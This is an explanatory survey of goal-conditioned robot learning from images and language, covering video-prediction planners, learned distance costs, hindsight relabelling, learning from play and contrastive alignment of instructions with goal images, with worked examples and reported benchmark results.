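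In the 2018 system, the user could supply a photograph of the goal and mark the object in it. A separate network aligned the current image with both the starting image and the goal image, and the system used each alignment to find the marked point in the current image. Matching with the starting image works best early in the movement, and with the goal image near the end. The planner gave more weight to whichever match had the closer colour. The rest of the photograph did not enter the planning cost, so background clutter did no harm.

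For pushes of 15 centimetres, the system succeeded 83% of the time with each of the three tracking methods. For pushes of 30 centimetres, it succeeded 66% of the time with this alignment, 45% with a standard object tracker and 20% with the video model's own predictions of where the point had gone. Success meant ending within about 7.5 centimetres of the target.

A single video model also handled 16 varied tasks, including folding cloth. Ebert and colleagues report that 75% of trials on these tasks succeeded, compared with 18.75% for a hand-written routine that grasped the object at the marked point and carried it to the target. This routine was a weak baseline because it was simple and ran without feedback, but the video planner also ran without tracking in this test.

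### Why pixel error misleads

A planner can use a whole goal image by subtracting it from the predicted frame and adding up the squared differences. Ebert and colleagues call this naive because large things, such as the arm and its shadow, dominate the total. In a common failure, the planner matched the arm's position in the goal image and disregarded smaller objects.

In a hypothetical small greyscale image, the arm covers 300 pixels and the cup covers 30. Each of these pixels differs by 1 unit of brightness from the table and the plate, which are the same shade. The goal image shows the cup on the plate and the arm at the edge of the table. An object in the wrong place causes errors both where it is and where it should be.

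| Imagined future | Error from the arm | Error from the cup | Pixel cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup in place, arm not yet withdrawn | 600 | 0 | 600 |
| Cup 30 cm from its place, arm as in the goal image | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Cup 10 cm from its place, arm as in the goal image | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Cup half overlapping its place, arm as in the goal image | 0 | 30 | 30 |

Moving the arm to its position in the goal image and leaving the cup alone gives a tenth of the pixel error of putting the cup in place with the arm elsewhere. Any goal image over-specifies the task by including the arm, but pixel error makes this worse because it weights each object by its area. Pixel error also fails to reward partial progress. The cup is 8 centimetres wide, so pushing it from 30 centimetres away to 10 does not reduce the error. The planner can use the error to guide the cup only when the cup is nearly in place.

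Withdrawing the arm after the push would bring the cost down to zero, so a planner that looked far enough ahead would find the right answer. Video models could not predict that far with any accuracy.

### Other measures of distance

Xie, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Few-Shot Goal Inference for Visuomotor Learning and Planning*, used several pictures of success instead of one. To request "fork to the right of the plate", a person supplies five photographs with the fork in different places to the right. A network adapts to these examples and then estimates the probability that a new image also shows success. This makes a picture goal more like an instruction, because many end states can satisfy it.

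Five examples are enough only because the network has practised on many other tasks. The researchers labelled successes and failures for 122 arrangements of objects, with the arm in a random position in each photograph so that the network would learn to ignore the arm. In a simulated navigation test, an agent trained on the classifier's output reached the right object in 77.8% of trials, compared with 33.0% for pixel distance. But an optimiser can exploit errors in a learned cost function. On a rope-shaping task, training often raised the classifier's score even though the rope was in the wrong shape.

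A third option is the distance between latents, which Xie and colleagues also tried. They used an autoencoder, a network trained to compress an image into a short vector, called a latent, and reconstruct the image from it. This did better than pixel distance in the navigation test, at 44.0%, but slightly worse on the rope. *Hierarchical Foresight* (Nair and Finn, 2019) found it clearly worse in a simulated maze, where success fell from 93% with pixel distance to 62% with latent distance at the easiest level, and from 33% to 23% at the hardest. The latent distance was close to zero whenever the agent was reasonably near the goal, so the search often stopped short. Nothing in an autoencoder's training makes the distance between two latents reflect how much work remains.

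Tian, Nair and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Based Visual Planning with Self-Supervised Functional Distances*, trained a cost for that purpose. Their network estimates how many steps the robot would need to get from one image to another. It uses a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, multiplied by a discount γ for each step of delay, so the value Q of a situation d steps from the goal is γ^d. Reversing the formula gives the distance:

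d = log Q / log γ

With γ = 0.9, a value of 0.59 corresponds to 5 steps. The robot was not pursuing these goals when the training data was recorded, and hindsight relabelling supplied many of the goal images. A network trained only on goals that the robot did reach would underestimate the distance to all others. The researchers therefore added goal images from other recordings in which the arm was in nearly the same pose but the objects were probably elsewhere. These examples teach the network to avoid the mistake in the cup example, which was to assume that the goal is near because the arm matches.

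On a real robot, planning with this distance opened a drawer in 8 of 10 attempts and closed it in 7 of 10. Planning with pixel error opened it in 5 and never closed it. Tian and colleagues point out that matching the arm's position in the goal image does not close the drawer. However, their method was less precise when the arm itself had to end up in a particular position.

The distance was also much less useful without a world model. In a simulated task with one object to push, the same network succeeded 19.2% of the time when it chose actions directly and 55.2% when a planner used it to score predicted frames. In 2021, researchers also began to score predicted frames against a sentence.

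### Pictures along the way

Besides using a better cost, a planner can deal with a distant goal by creating nearer ones. Nair and Finn give the example of opening a drawer and putting a book inside. A picture of the finished scene provides almost no guidance until the last stage, but pictures of the hand on the handle, the open drawer and the hand at the book would each provide some. Their system, hierarchical visual foresight, generates such subgoal images itself, so the user supplies only a single goal image. The planning cost is still pixel error.

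The system has to choose subgoals that are useful and possible. It searches over the latents of a generative model that has learned what scenes from the robot's surroundings look like. Each latent has only eight numbers, and the model turns it into a picture. For every candidate set of subgoals, the system plans from the current image to the first subgoal, from there to the next and so on up to the goal image, and notes the predicted cost of each segment. With K subgoals s_1 to s_K between the start s_0 and the goal s_g, it looks for

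min over s_1, …, s_K of max{C(s_0, s_1), C(s_1, s_2), …, C(s_K, s_g)}

where C is the cost that the planner expects for a segment. The set with the lowest worst segment wins. Minimising the sum would not necessarily break up the task. On a straight path of 12 centimetres, a subgoal after 1 centimetre and one after 6 give the same total, but the longest segment is 11 centimetres in one case and 6 in the other. In practice the choice mattered little. With two subgoals, success in the hardest maze was 54% for the worst segment and 53% for the average.

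The subgoals themselves mattered more. In that maze, success rose from 33% without subgoals to 47% with one and 54% with two. On a simulated desk, where the robot had to close a sliding door and push two blocks off the table, success was about 15% with no subgoals or one, and over 42% with two. Planning further ahead was not a reliable substitute, because a longer plan is also harder to search for. Without subgoals, plans of 5, 10 and 15 steps succeeded in 33%, 46% and 31% of maze trials.

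More subgoals are also harder to search for. Performance fell with more than two, and the method failed with five or more. The search takes a lot of computation because testing each set of subgoals requires a separate search for the actions to reach them. With two subgoals and five rounds at each level, the published settings imply about three million predicted futures (5 × 200 sets of subgoals × 3 segments × 5 × 200 action sequences), so the system chose its subgoals only once, at the start. Nair and Finn also tried placing subgoals by hand at the gaps in the maze walls. These usually did best but still did not always lead to success, which suggests that the video model and the pixel cost were the remaining bottleneck. On real images, they checked only that the generated subgoals looked sensible and did not test them on a real robot.

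### Faster video, and what still limited it

By 2022, transformers, the networks behind large language models, could generate better video, but they normally produced it one token at a time, with each token encoding a small patch of a frame. With 256 tokens per frame, predicting ten frames takes 2,560 passes through the network, and a planner needs hundreds of such predictions for every decision.

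Gupta, Tian and colleagues (2022), in *MaskViT*, reduced the number of passes to five. During training, they hid between half and nearly all of the tokens in the future frames and had the network fill them in. To predict a video, the network starts with every future token hidden and guesses all of them at once. It keeps the guesses with the highest confidence, hides the rest again and repeats. The researchers had to add randomness to the choice of which guesses to keep, because without it the predicted videos showed little or no motion.

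They then used the model to plan actions for a real robot arm, minimising the pixel error between the predicted images and a whole goal image. The arm had to push a bowl to a place on the table or sweep an object into a dustpan, and a trial succeeded if the object ended within 8 centimetres of its goal.

| Training data | Successes in 30 trials |
|---|---|
| RoboNet, a collection of 15 million frames from seven kinds of arm, plus recordings from the test robot | 18 |
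| RoboNet first, then recordings from the test robot | 16 |
| RoboNet only | 1 |
| No model, random movements | 1 |

Pixel error can therefore work when the robot has to push one fairly large object a short distance. But the model was useless on a new robot until it was trained on recordings from that robot, in this case 4,000 sequences of random movements. Trained on RoboNet alone, the network could not accurately reproduce the arm and background.

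Planning also remained slow. One round of the cross-entropy method, with 256 candidates, took about 6.5 seconds on eight graphics cards. Each plan took three rounds, so the robot computed for almost 20 seconds before every three steps. In 2016, Finn and Levine's much simpler model had run fast enough on a single card to control the arm in real time, but only by predicting less than a second ahead.

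Planning horizons stayed short throughout the period. MaskViT planned 10 steps ahead. Ebert and colleagues wrote that their tasks usually involved only one or two objects, which had to stay in view the whole time. Their method could not handle putting something in a box and closing it. *Discovering and Achieving Goals via World Models* (2021) identifies short planning horizons as the limitation of earlier planners and instead trains a policy using a long-range estimate of the distance to the goal.

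Predictions were blurred partly because researchers trained the models to minimize squared error. If a push might send the cup left or right with equal probability, the single frame with the lowest expected squared error shows a half-transparent cup in both places. That frame also distorts the planning cost. In the toy image with the 30-pixel cup, suppose the goal is on the left. The cup's true cost is 0 half the time and 60 the other half, or 30 on average, but the blurred frame has a cost of only 15. The risky push therefore looks better than one that reliably leaves the cup half overlapping its goal position, although both have an average cost of 30. Some later models, including the one Nair and Finn used, avoided this averaging by sampling one possible future at a time. MaskViT's frames flickered because the network that turned frames into tokens treated each frame separately.

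*A Control-Centric Benchmark for Video Prediction* (2023) trained several versions of two video models and used them to plan. Versions with better image-quality scores did not always plan better, and some with almost identical scores differed widely in how well they controlled the robot. Image quality depends on every pixel, while the outcome of a push may depend on a few pixels at the edge of a cup. *iVideoGPT* (2024), a transformer model, did far better than its rivals on two of the benchmark's tasks, but its average only matched that of SVG′, a model from 2019. V-JEPA 2-AC, released in 2025, predicts latents instead of frames, and its developers compared it with a planner built on the video generator Cosmos.

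## Policies trained to reach any recorded frame, 2018 to 2022

A ten-second recording of a robot pushing a cup contains many goals that the robot reached, even if nobody requested them. Video planners used such recordings to learn how objects respond to actions, but they had to search for a plan at every decision. From 2018, researchers also used such recordings to train goal-conditioned policies, which act on a goal image without predicting video. In *Actionable Models* (2021), Chebotar, Hausman and colleagues point out that most planners also need a separate cost function, whereas their network directly estimates the probability that the future will look like the goal image.

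### Hindsight relabelling

These policies get their training goals from hindsight relabelling. In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) explain the idea with a hockey player whose shot misses to the right of the net. The same movements would have scored if the net had been further to the right, so a learner can store them as a success at that other goal.

They first tried this on a puzzle in which a program flips one bit at a time to turn a random string of bits into a target string. A standard learning algorithm, rewarded only for an exact match, solved strings of up to 13 bits. With relabelling it solved strings of up to 50. They then trained a simulated arm to push, slide and lift objects. The goals in those tasks were object positions, not images, but the procedure carries over to images:

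1. Take a recorded trajectory of camera images and actions.
2. Pick one frame as the current observation, say frame 20, and a later one as the goal, say frame 60.
3. Train the policy to output the action that the robot took at frame 20 when it receives these two images.
4. Do the same for frames 21 to 59, whose actions also led to frame 60, and then pick another goal.

The simplest form of this training, called goal-conditioned behavioural cloning, minimises −log π(a_t | o_t, o_g), where a_t is the recorded action, o_t is the earlier frame and o_g is the goal frame. The policy learns to give the recorded action a high probability. The goal must be reachable from the earlier frame because the robot reached it.

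Each frame in a trajectory can be paired with any later frame as its goal, so 100 frames give 99 + 98 + … + 1 = 4,950 pairs of a state and a goal. A person who watches the recording and types "put the cup on the plate" adds one goal. The 4,950 pairs are worth much less than 4,950 separate recordings, because neighbouring frames look almost the same and the robot took only 99 actions. *Goal-conditioned Imitation Learning* (2019) treats relabelling demonstrations as data augmentation. In its preliminary tests with images, behavioural cloning still failed completely with fewer than 20 demonstrations.

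Image goals became the default for unlabelled robot data mainly because they require no extra labelling. *Goal Representations for Instruction Following* (Myers, He and colleagues, 2023) had instructions for only 7,000 of its 54,000 trajectories, but the last frame of any trajectory can serve as its goal image.

Relabelling changes the goal but not the action. Suppose frame 50 shows the cup in the gripper above the middle of the table, on its way to the plate. If frame 50 is the goal, the cup should end up there, but the recording only shows the robot carrying it past. *Learning Distance-Conditioned Object Transport for Humanoid Loco-Manipulation from a Single Motion Clip* (2026) gives this as one reason why relabelling alone does not teach a robot to stop at an intermediate point.

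### Practising on imagined goals

Nair, Pong and colleagues (2018), in *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals*, had a robot collect its own data by practising. Their method, RIG, starts with images from random movements and uses them to train a variational autoencoder. This is an autoencoder whose latents roughly follow a bell curve, so a random draw from the curve usually corresponds to a plausible scene. Each draw gives the robot a new goal to practise on. The reward for a step is the negative distance between the latent z of the resulting image and the latent z_g of the goal:

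r = −‖z − z_g‖

A reinforcement learning algorithm uses these rewards to train a Q-function, which estimates how much reward will follow an action, and a policy, which picks actions with high estimates.

With this reward, the algorithm can score any recorded step against any goal, including one the robot never reached. A step that moves the latent from (0, 0) to (1, 0) earns −2 if the goal is (3, 0) and −4 if it is (−3, 0). RIG therefore took half of its relabelled goals from the bell curve and half from later frames of the same trajectory. In simulated pushing, this mixture did much better than either source alone.

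On a real Sawyer arm, RIG learned to reach positions shown in goal images after about an hour of practice. Learning to push a puck took about two and a half times as many samples. Over 15 trials, the puck ended an average of 4.5 centimetres from its goal, compared with 14.9 for hindsight experience replay. That baseline used raw images and pixel error as its reward, so the gap is stronger evidence for using latents than for imagining goals. The result does not show that latent distance is a good measure in general. RIG's scenes held little besides an arm and a puck, and in Nair and Finn's maze latent distance did worse than pixel error.

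RIG also assumes that the robot can reach any scene in its data at any time. Nair, Pong and colleagues (2019), in *Contextual Imagined Goals for Self-Supervised Robotic Learning*, gave the simulated puck a random colour in every episode, and RIG never improved on its initial random policy. Many of its practice goals were impossible, such as a red puck in the corner when the table held only a blue one. They fixed this by computing part of the latent from the first image of the episode. That part holds what stays the same, such as the colour, and the system samples only the part that can change, such as the position. The policy then performed nearly as well as one that received the objects' true positions.

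### Learning from play

Random movements rarely open a drawer, so Lynch, Khansari and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Latent Plans from Play*, recorded people controlling a simulated arm in virtual reality however they liked. The arm stood at a desk with a block, a drawer, a sliding door and three buttons. For the same recording time, this play covered 4.2 times as many different arrangements of the objects as demonstrations of 18 set tasks, and 14.4 times as many as random movements.

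The simpler of their two methods, Play-GCBC, applies goal-conditioned behavioural cloning to short windows of play, using the last frame of each window as the goal. This is difficult because people do the same thing in different ways. If a ball ends up in a cup, someone may have placed, tossed or bounced it in, so the data pairs similar starts and goals with conflicting actions.

Play-LMP, their main method, adds a latent plan, z, which stands for the way of doing it. During training, a recognition encoder reads the whole window and produces a distribution over plans. A proposal encoder sees only the first and last frames and learns to predict that distribution. The policy receives the current observation, the goal and a plan sampled from the recognition encoder, and learns to reproduce the actions. For a window of κ steps, the training loss is

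−(1/κ) Σ log π(a_t | s_t, s_g, z) + β · KL(recognised plans ‖ proposed plans)

where KL measures how far apart the two distributions are and β sets its weight. When the robot has a new goal, there is no finished window to recognise, so the proposal encoder suggests a plan from the current image and the goal image. The robot follows the plan for 32 steps, about a second, and then samples another.

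One Play-LMP policy succeeded in 85.5% of attempts on the 18 tasks. Eighteen separate policies, each trained on 100 demonstrations of its own task, averaged 70.3%. Play-LMP reached 71.8% even when it was trained on only 30 minutes of play, compared with 90 minutes of demonstrations for the separate policies. It also tended to try again after a failure, perhaps because people at play drop things and pick them up, which a demonstrator would edit out. These models received the exact positions of the block, drawer, door and buttons, so the percentages don't measure how well the method handles image goals. Lynch and colleagues also ran the comparison with images, and Play-LMP again did better. A follow-up in 2020 added language instructions to the same approach.

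### Learning which actions would fail

Imitation can only copy what someone did, so it needs data with reasonably good behaviour. Chebotar and colleagues had over 800,000 episodes from seven robot arms, more than six months of robot time, but the data came from earlier reinforcement learning experiments on 12 tasks, with success rates from 5% to 55%. The robots had collected it without goal images. Chebotar and colleagues trained a Q-function, Q(s, a, g), to estimate the probability that the robot reaches goal image g after taking action a in state s. The robot uses a small cross-entropy search, with two rounds of 64 candidates, to look for the action with the highest value.

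Relabelled data is a poor basis for training a network to estimate the value of actions, because every example reaches its goal. Without examples of failure, the network can assign high values to untried actions, and the search then picks those. For example, if the network assigns 0.9 to the recorded action "right", 0.95 to the untried action "left" and 0.1 to the untried action "up", the robot goes left even though no data supports that choice.

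The solution was to add untried actions to the training data and teach the network that their value is zero:

loss = (Q(s, a, g) − y)² + (Q(s, ã, g) − 0)²

Here a is the recorded action and ã an untried one. The target y is 1 if the next frame is the goal, and otherwise the slightly discounted value of the policy's next action. The method samples untried actions in proportion to exp(Q), so it most often corrects the ones the network values most. In the example, it would pick "left" 70% of the time and "up" 30%. This is deliberately pessimistic. Going left might work, but the network will give it a high value only if some recording shows that it does.

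They also wanted the robot to reach goals when no single episode showed the whole path. One episode might end with the cup in the gripper, and another might start there and end with the cup on the plate. Their technique, goal chaining, assigns an episode a random goal from anywhere in the dataset. The reward at the episode's last step is the network's own value estimate for that goal. If the network has learned from the second episode that the cup can be moved from the gripper to the plate, training spreads that value back through the first.

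On the real robots, the policy put an object into a container in 66% of attempts, but in only 8% when trained without goal chaining. Q-learning on relabelled data without the penalty for untried actions scored 0% on every skill. In simulation, the full method beat goal-conditioned behavioural cloning on all four tasks. Another baseline, which used random goals as examples of failure, learned only the easiest task, probably because a random image from another scene is too easy to tell apart from the real goal.

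### Similarity as the chance of arriving

Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, dropped the reward and the step-by-step value updates. They trained two encoders, φ for a state together with an action and ψ for a possible later state, and scored a match by multiplying their outputs:

f(s, a, g) = φ(s, a) · ψ(g)

The training task is to tell real futures from random ones. A positive example pairs a state and action with a state from later in the same trajectory, and a negative example pairs them with a later state drawn at random from the data. With perfect training, the score becomes

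f(s, a, g) = log [ p(g | s, a) / p(g) ]

where p(g | s, a) is the chance of meeting g later on, with early arrivals counting more, and p(g) is how common g is in the data overall.

Suppose "cup on plate" makes up 2% of all later states, 10% of those that follow grasping the cup and 1% of those that follow pushing the spoon. Grasping scores log(10/2) = 1.6 and pushing scores log(1/2) = −0.7, so a policy that maximises the score grasps the cup. The 2% is p(g), which is unknown in practice, but it is the same for every action and so doesn't affect which one scores highest.

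Two states are similar here if one tends to lead to the other, whereas similarity in an ordinary autoencoder isn't tied to what the robot can do. However, the estimate describes how often the behaviour in the data led to the goal, not how often a robot trying to reach it would succeed. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that training on these scores still improves the policy, but the proof relies on idealised assumptions and a filter on the training examples. They left the filter out of their main experiments because it sometimes hurt performance.

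All the tests were in simulation. From images, the method made some progress on pushing a puck and on moving an object between bins, though its success rate stayed below 50%. Three earlier approaches made no progress on either task. A comparison on a fixed dataset gives better evidence about relabelling itself, although it used a simulated walking robot in mazes and no images. In the two largest mazes, goal-conditioned behavioural cloning reached 32.4% and 36.9% of goals. Adding the contrastive score to the cloning objective raised these figures to 48.6% and 54.1%. It evidently helps to know which actions make a goal more likely, in addition to copying the actions that preceded it.

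### Photographs that are not recorded frames

Unlike a user's photograph, a relabelled goal comes from the trajectory that the policy is learning from. *Understanding Hindsight Goal Relabeling from a Divergence Minimization Perspective* (2022) formally distinguishes hindsight goals, which come from the distribution of states that follow a given state and action, from the goals that a policy must pursue, which come from a separate distribution fixed in advance. The two distributions are not guaranteed to overlap.

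According to *PLATO* (2022), Play-LMP trains on chunks of play that last one to two seconds. Laying a table takes minutes, so a photograph of a laid table shows a goal that takes much longer to reach than any the policy has practised on. Goal chaining extends the range, but Chebotar and colleagues say their system still cannot move a large number of objects in one episode.

The photograph may also be from another day, with different light, a camera that has since moved and no spoon on the table. *RoboCat* (2023) lists such differences among the difficulties of learning from goal images. Relabelling does little to help, because the two images in a pair usually have the same light and camera position, so the policy gets little practice at ignoring changes in them.

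The arm's position in the goal image can also cause problems. In a relabelled frame with the cup on the plate, the arm is wherever it was at that moment, often right above the cup. A user who arranges the cup by hand will probably photograph it with the arm parked or out of view. The photograph may also show the arm in a pose it can no longer reach because a box is now in the way. No sequence of actions can then reproduce the picture, though many would put the cup on the plate.

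The main experiments mostly avoided these differences:

| Method | Goals in training | Goals in testing |
|---|---|---|
| RIG | Samples from the autoencoder and later frames | Images of the same simulated scene, set to the goal position |
| Play-LMP | Last frame of a short window | Last frame of a held-out demonstration, starting from that demonstration's first state |
| Actionable Models | Later frames and random frames from the dataset | Photographs from the robot's own camera, just before the objects were moved back |
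| Contrastive method | Later states of the same trajectory | Goals from the simulated tasks, in the same format as the observations |

Chebotar and colleagues placed the objects in their goal arrangement, took the picture and then moved the objects away, so the picture always matched the scene the robot worked in. They kept the arm in the picture because relabelled goals usually include it. Both choices are sensible for measuring what the policy has learned, but they don't show how it would handle an ordinary user's photograph. The researchers list as a limitation that the goal image has to be consistent with the current scene.

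Some experiments varied one condition. RIG trained with two pucks on the table and still worked with none, one or two. When Lynch and colleagues shifted the arm's starting position, play-trained policies kept working better than demonstration-trained ones, though this tested an unusual start rather than an unusual goal. When Eysenbach and colleagues attached the camera to the moving hand, success at pushing fell from 75% to about 35%. They also trained the policy with the moving camera, so the drop shows how much harder the task is when the puck is sometimes out of view, not the effect of mismatched viewpoints.

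A later experiment suggests how much the irrelevant parts of a goal reduce success. Vélez García, Cazorla and Pomares (2026), in *Goal Sets, Not Goal States*, observe that a robot that reaches a state has also reached every set of states that contains it. When they relabel a later state as the goal, they therefore add a mask that selects which of its variables count, for example only the position of a cube. At test time, the user sets the mask. Averaged over five learning algorithms and a suite of simulated manipulation tasks, success rose from 24.5% with full-state goals to 55.0% with masks. Training only on the variables that the official task checks gave 60.6%. In simple mazes, where little of the state is irrelevant, masks made almost no difference.

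The mask brings a goal state closer to the set of acceptable outcomes that an instruction describes. But it works because the simulator provides separate numbers for the cube, the gripper and the joints. A photograph has only pixels, and no mask fixed in advance can pick out the cup's position wherever the cup is.

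## One representation for pictures and sentences, 2020 to 2026

A sentence, unlike a fixed mask, can identify a cup wherever it stands, but most robot recordings come without sentences. From 2020, researchers tried to train policies mostly on image goals, which hindsight relabelling supplies without human annotation, and to use a small number of labelled recordings to teach the policies what sentences mean. This works only if the policy receives roughly the same input from a sentence as from a picture of the same task.

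### Two encoders and one policy

Corey Lynch and Pierre Sermanet extended Play-LMP in this way in *Language Conditioned Imitation Learning over Unstructured Data*. They reused about seven hours of play at the simulated desk, cut into roughly 10 million overlapping windows of one to two seconds. People watched 10,000 of these windows, or 0.1%, and typed for each one the instruction that would take the robot from the first frame to the last.

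One encoder turns a goal image into a vector z of 32 numbers, and another turns a sentence into a vector of the same size. A single policy receives the camera image and z, with no sign of which encoder produced it. Each training step takes a batch of windows with image goals and a batch with sentences, and averages the two imitation losses:

loss = −½ [log π(a | o, z_image) + log π(a′ | o′, z_text)]

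Any compatibility between the two encoders comes from the same policy having to act correctly on the output of both, since no term in this formula compares a picture with a sentence. The policy can learn to grasp and slide things from millions of unlabelled windows, so it needs the sentences mainly to learn which behaviour goes with which words.

| Training data | Goal in the test | 18 single tasks (%) | Chains of four tasks (%) |
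|---|---|---|---|
| 100 labelled demonstrations per task | Sentence | 20.0 | 7.1 |
| Play, cut to the same recording time, plus labelled windows | Sentence | 47.1 | 25.0 |
| All play, no labels | Goal image | 66.4 | 53.0 |
| All play plus labelled windows | Sentence | 68.6 | 52.1 |
| Same, with a pretrained sentence encoder | Sentence | 74.1 | 61.8 |

The robot did as well with sentences as with goal images, within the margin of error. The pretrained sentence encoder improved results further, especially with new wordings. On about 15,000 instructions with synonyms that the training data lacked, the robot succeeded 60.2% of the time with the encoder and 37.6% without it. With the encoder, it even followed instructions in 16 other languages, succeeding 56.0% of the time. The new wordings and languages all described behaviours the robot had already learned. All the tests used one simulated desk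 with a fixed set of objects, and about three-quarters of the ordinary test instructions also appeared in the training data.

### Matching videos with sentences

A loss can also directly penalise the distance between the two kinds of vector. *BC-Z* (Jang, Irpan and colleagues, 2022) did this with real robots, using videos of people instead of goal images. The dataset had 25,877 robot demonstrations of 100 tasks and 18,726 videos of people doing the same tasks in homes and offices. A frozen language model turned the command for each task into a vector of 512 numbers. The video encoder was trained to produce a vector that led the policy to the demonstrated actions and had a small cosine distance from the command's vector. Without the distance term, the encoder tended to overfit to the objects in the opening scene and generalised poorly.

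On 29 new tasks in cluttered scenes, the policy succeeded 32% of the time when given a sentence and 4% when given human videos. On 21 of the training tasks, it succeeded 42% of the time with a bare task number, 40% with a sentence and 24% with unfamiliar videos. Jang and colleagues conclude that the sentence vectors were good enough and that control was the main bottleneck. But each task had only one command, so the video encoder saw just 100 target vectors in training. It could learn to recognise 100 tasks without learning what "grapes" and "red bowl" each contribute to a vector. This probably explains part of the fall to 4% on new tasks.

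Another weakness of a distance term is that it pulls matching pairs together without pushing wrong pairs apart. "Lift the red block" and "lift the blue block" differ by one word, and a language model trained only on text may give them very similar vectors. The vector for a video of the red block can then be close to both.

Mees, Hermann and Burgard (2022), in *What Matters in Language Conditioned Robotic Imitation Learning over Unstructured Data*, tried a contrastive loss instead. It raises the cosine similarity between a video sequence and its instruction, and lowers it for every other instruction in the batch. They took the loss from CLIP, a model OpenAI had trained to match images with captions from the web. They compared this loss with the alternatives within one system, on chains of five instructions in CALVIN, where 1% of the data had labels.

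| Loss that links video and language | Instructions completed in a row, out of five |
|---|---|
| None | 2.29 |
| Classifier that judges whether a video and a sentence match | 2.29 |
| Distance to the sentence vector, as in BC-Z | 2.45 |
| Contrastive | 2.64 |

The averages varied by at most 0.07 between training runs, so the advantage of the contrastive loss is probably real. Mees and colleagues suspect the contrastive loss beats the classifier because it uses more mismatched pairs. In a batch of 32 sequences, it contrasts each sequence with 31 wrong sentences, which makes 992 mismatched pairs, while the classifier gets 32 from one shuffle of the batch.

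The gain is useful but modest, and other parts of the system mattered as much. Without the part of the policy that uses the gripper's camera, the average fell to 2.24. The full system, trained in three simulated environments and tested in a fourth, completed an average of 0.67 instructions in a row.

### Aligning a sentence with a change

Mees and colleagues compared a sentence with a whole video sequence, but an image-goal policy takes only a single image as its goal. Myers and colleagues argued in 2023 that comparing the sentence with that image alone is a mistake, because an instruction usually describes what should change. Their example is "move the metal pan to the left". A photograph of the finished scene shows where the pan is but not where it was, so it doesn't show that the pan moved left.

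The same problem arises with instructions that do name a final position. Suppose the last frame of a recording shows the cup on the plate and the spoon on a towel. "Put the cup on the plate" and "put the spoon on the towel" both match that frame. If the spoon was already on the towel in the first frame, only "put the cup on the plate" describes what the robot did.

Their system, Goal Representations for Instruction Following (GRIF), therefore encodes the start image o₀ and the goal image o_g together. It measures how well a sentence ℓ fits the pair by

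C(o₀, o_g, ℓ) = cos(f(ℓ), h(o₀, o_g))

where f is the text encoder and h the encoder for pairs of images. The training loss is InfoNCE, the standard contrastive loss:

loss = −log [ exp(C⁺/τ) / (exp(C⁺/τ) + Σ exp(C⁻/τ)) ]

C⁺ is the similarity of the sentence to its own pair of images, the sum runs over the sentence's similarities C⁻ to pairs from other recordings, and τ is a number called the temperature. The fraction is the probability the model gives to the correct pair.

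If τ is 0.1 and a sentence has a similarity of 0.8 to the correct image pair and of 0.5 and 0.2 to two wrong ones, the exponentials are e⁸ ≈ 2,981, e⁵ ≈ 148 and e² ≈ 7. The correct pair gets a probability of 2,981/3,137, or about 0.95, and the loss is about 0.05. Swapping the 0.8 and the 0.5 would lower the probability to about 0.05 and raise the loss to about 3. The temperature τ controls how much a given gap in similarity affects the probability. With τ = 1, the original similarities would give the correct pair a probability of only 0.44. GRIF adds a matching term in the other direction, in which the model must find the right sentence for a pair of images.

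What the encoders learn depends on the mismatched pairs in each batch. If every recording in a batch came from a different kitchen, the model could match sentences to images by checking which objects are present, and would not need the start image. GRIF's developers therefore filled half of each batch with recordings stored next to each other, which usually come from the same scene. The encoder then has to detect what moved to tell apart two tasks with the same pan and towel.

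### Making CLIP take two images

Seven thousand labelled trajectories mention few objects compared with the captions on the web, so the developers started from CLIP. But CLIP takes one image. They stacked the start and goal images, copied the weights W of CLIP's first layer so that there was one set for each image, and halved them. The first layer then computes

½ (W o₀ + W o_g)

which is the average of what it would have computed for each image separately. The later layers receive numbers in the range they are used to, so most of what CLIP has learned remains usable.

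At this point the model can't distinguish the start image from the goal image, because swapping them leaves the average unchanged. Putting the cup on the plate and taking it off would produce the same vector. Contrastive training on labelled trajectories has to make the two sets of weights differ, and it evidently does so well enough.

The full procedure has two stages:

1. Train both encoders with the contrastive loss on the 7,000 labelled trajectories. GPT-3.5 supplied five paraphrases of every instruction for variety.
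2. Freeze the encoders and train one policy by behavioural cloning. It receives f(ℓ) for labelled trajectories and h(o₀, o_g) for all of them, including the 47,000 without labels.

A user then types a sentence, and the policy acts on f(ℓ) without any goal image.

### How well GRIF worked

The developers used a real WidowX arm in three toy kitchen scenes to test 15 instructions that were not in the training data. They ran ten trials for each of the first 11 instructions below and five for each of the last four. One baseline trains the two encoders and the policy as Lynch and Sermanet did, without a loss that links pictures and sentences. Another adds such a loss, based on cosine distance, as in BC-Z.

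| Instruction (success, %) | GRIF | Joint training only | Joint training with cosine distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the yellow bell pepper on the cloth | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Move the pan to the front | 100 | 60 | 0 |
| Put the pan on the towel | 80 | 30 | 90 |
| Move the bell pepper to the left of the table | 70 | 0 | 80 |
| Put the bell pepper in the pan | 80 | 10 | 30 |
| Put the knife on the purple cloth | 70 | 20 | 0 |
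| Place the knife in front of the microwave | 70 | 0 | 10 |
| Move the pan in front of the cloth | 60 | 30 | 0 |
| Put the mushroom in the metal pot | 90 | 50 | 40 |
| Put the spoon on the towel | 90 | 30 | 40 |
| Place the metal pot on top of the blue towel | 80 | 0 | 20 |
| Move the towel to the left | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Move the towel to the front | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Move the towel next to the cans | 60 | 0 | 20 |
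| Move the towel next to the microwave | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| Average | 81 | 30 | 45 |

A policy trained only on the labelled trajectories failed at all 15. The baselines did well when the towel was the only loose object and the instruction just gave a direction. When they failed in other cases, the robot often reached for the wrong object or put the right one in the wrong place. Both errors are failures to ground the instruction, which alignment should prevent.

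The baselines lacked CLIP, however, so the table doesn't separate the effect of the contrastive loss from that of better starting weights. Ablations, which remove one component at a time, give a better idea. These are the averages for the first eight instructions, all from one scene:

| Version | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Full GRIF | 74 |
| Without the unlabelled trajectories | 48 |
| Without the contrastive loss | 41 |
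| Sentence aligned with the goal image alone | 41 |
| Without CLIP | 8 |

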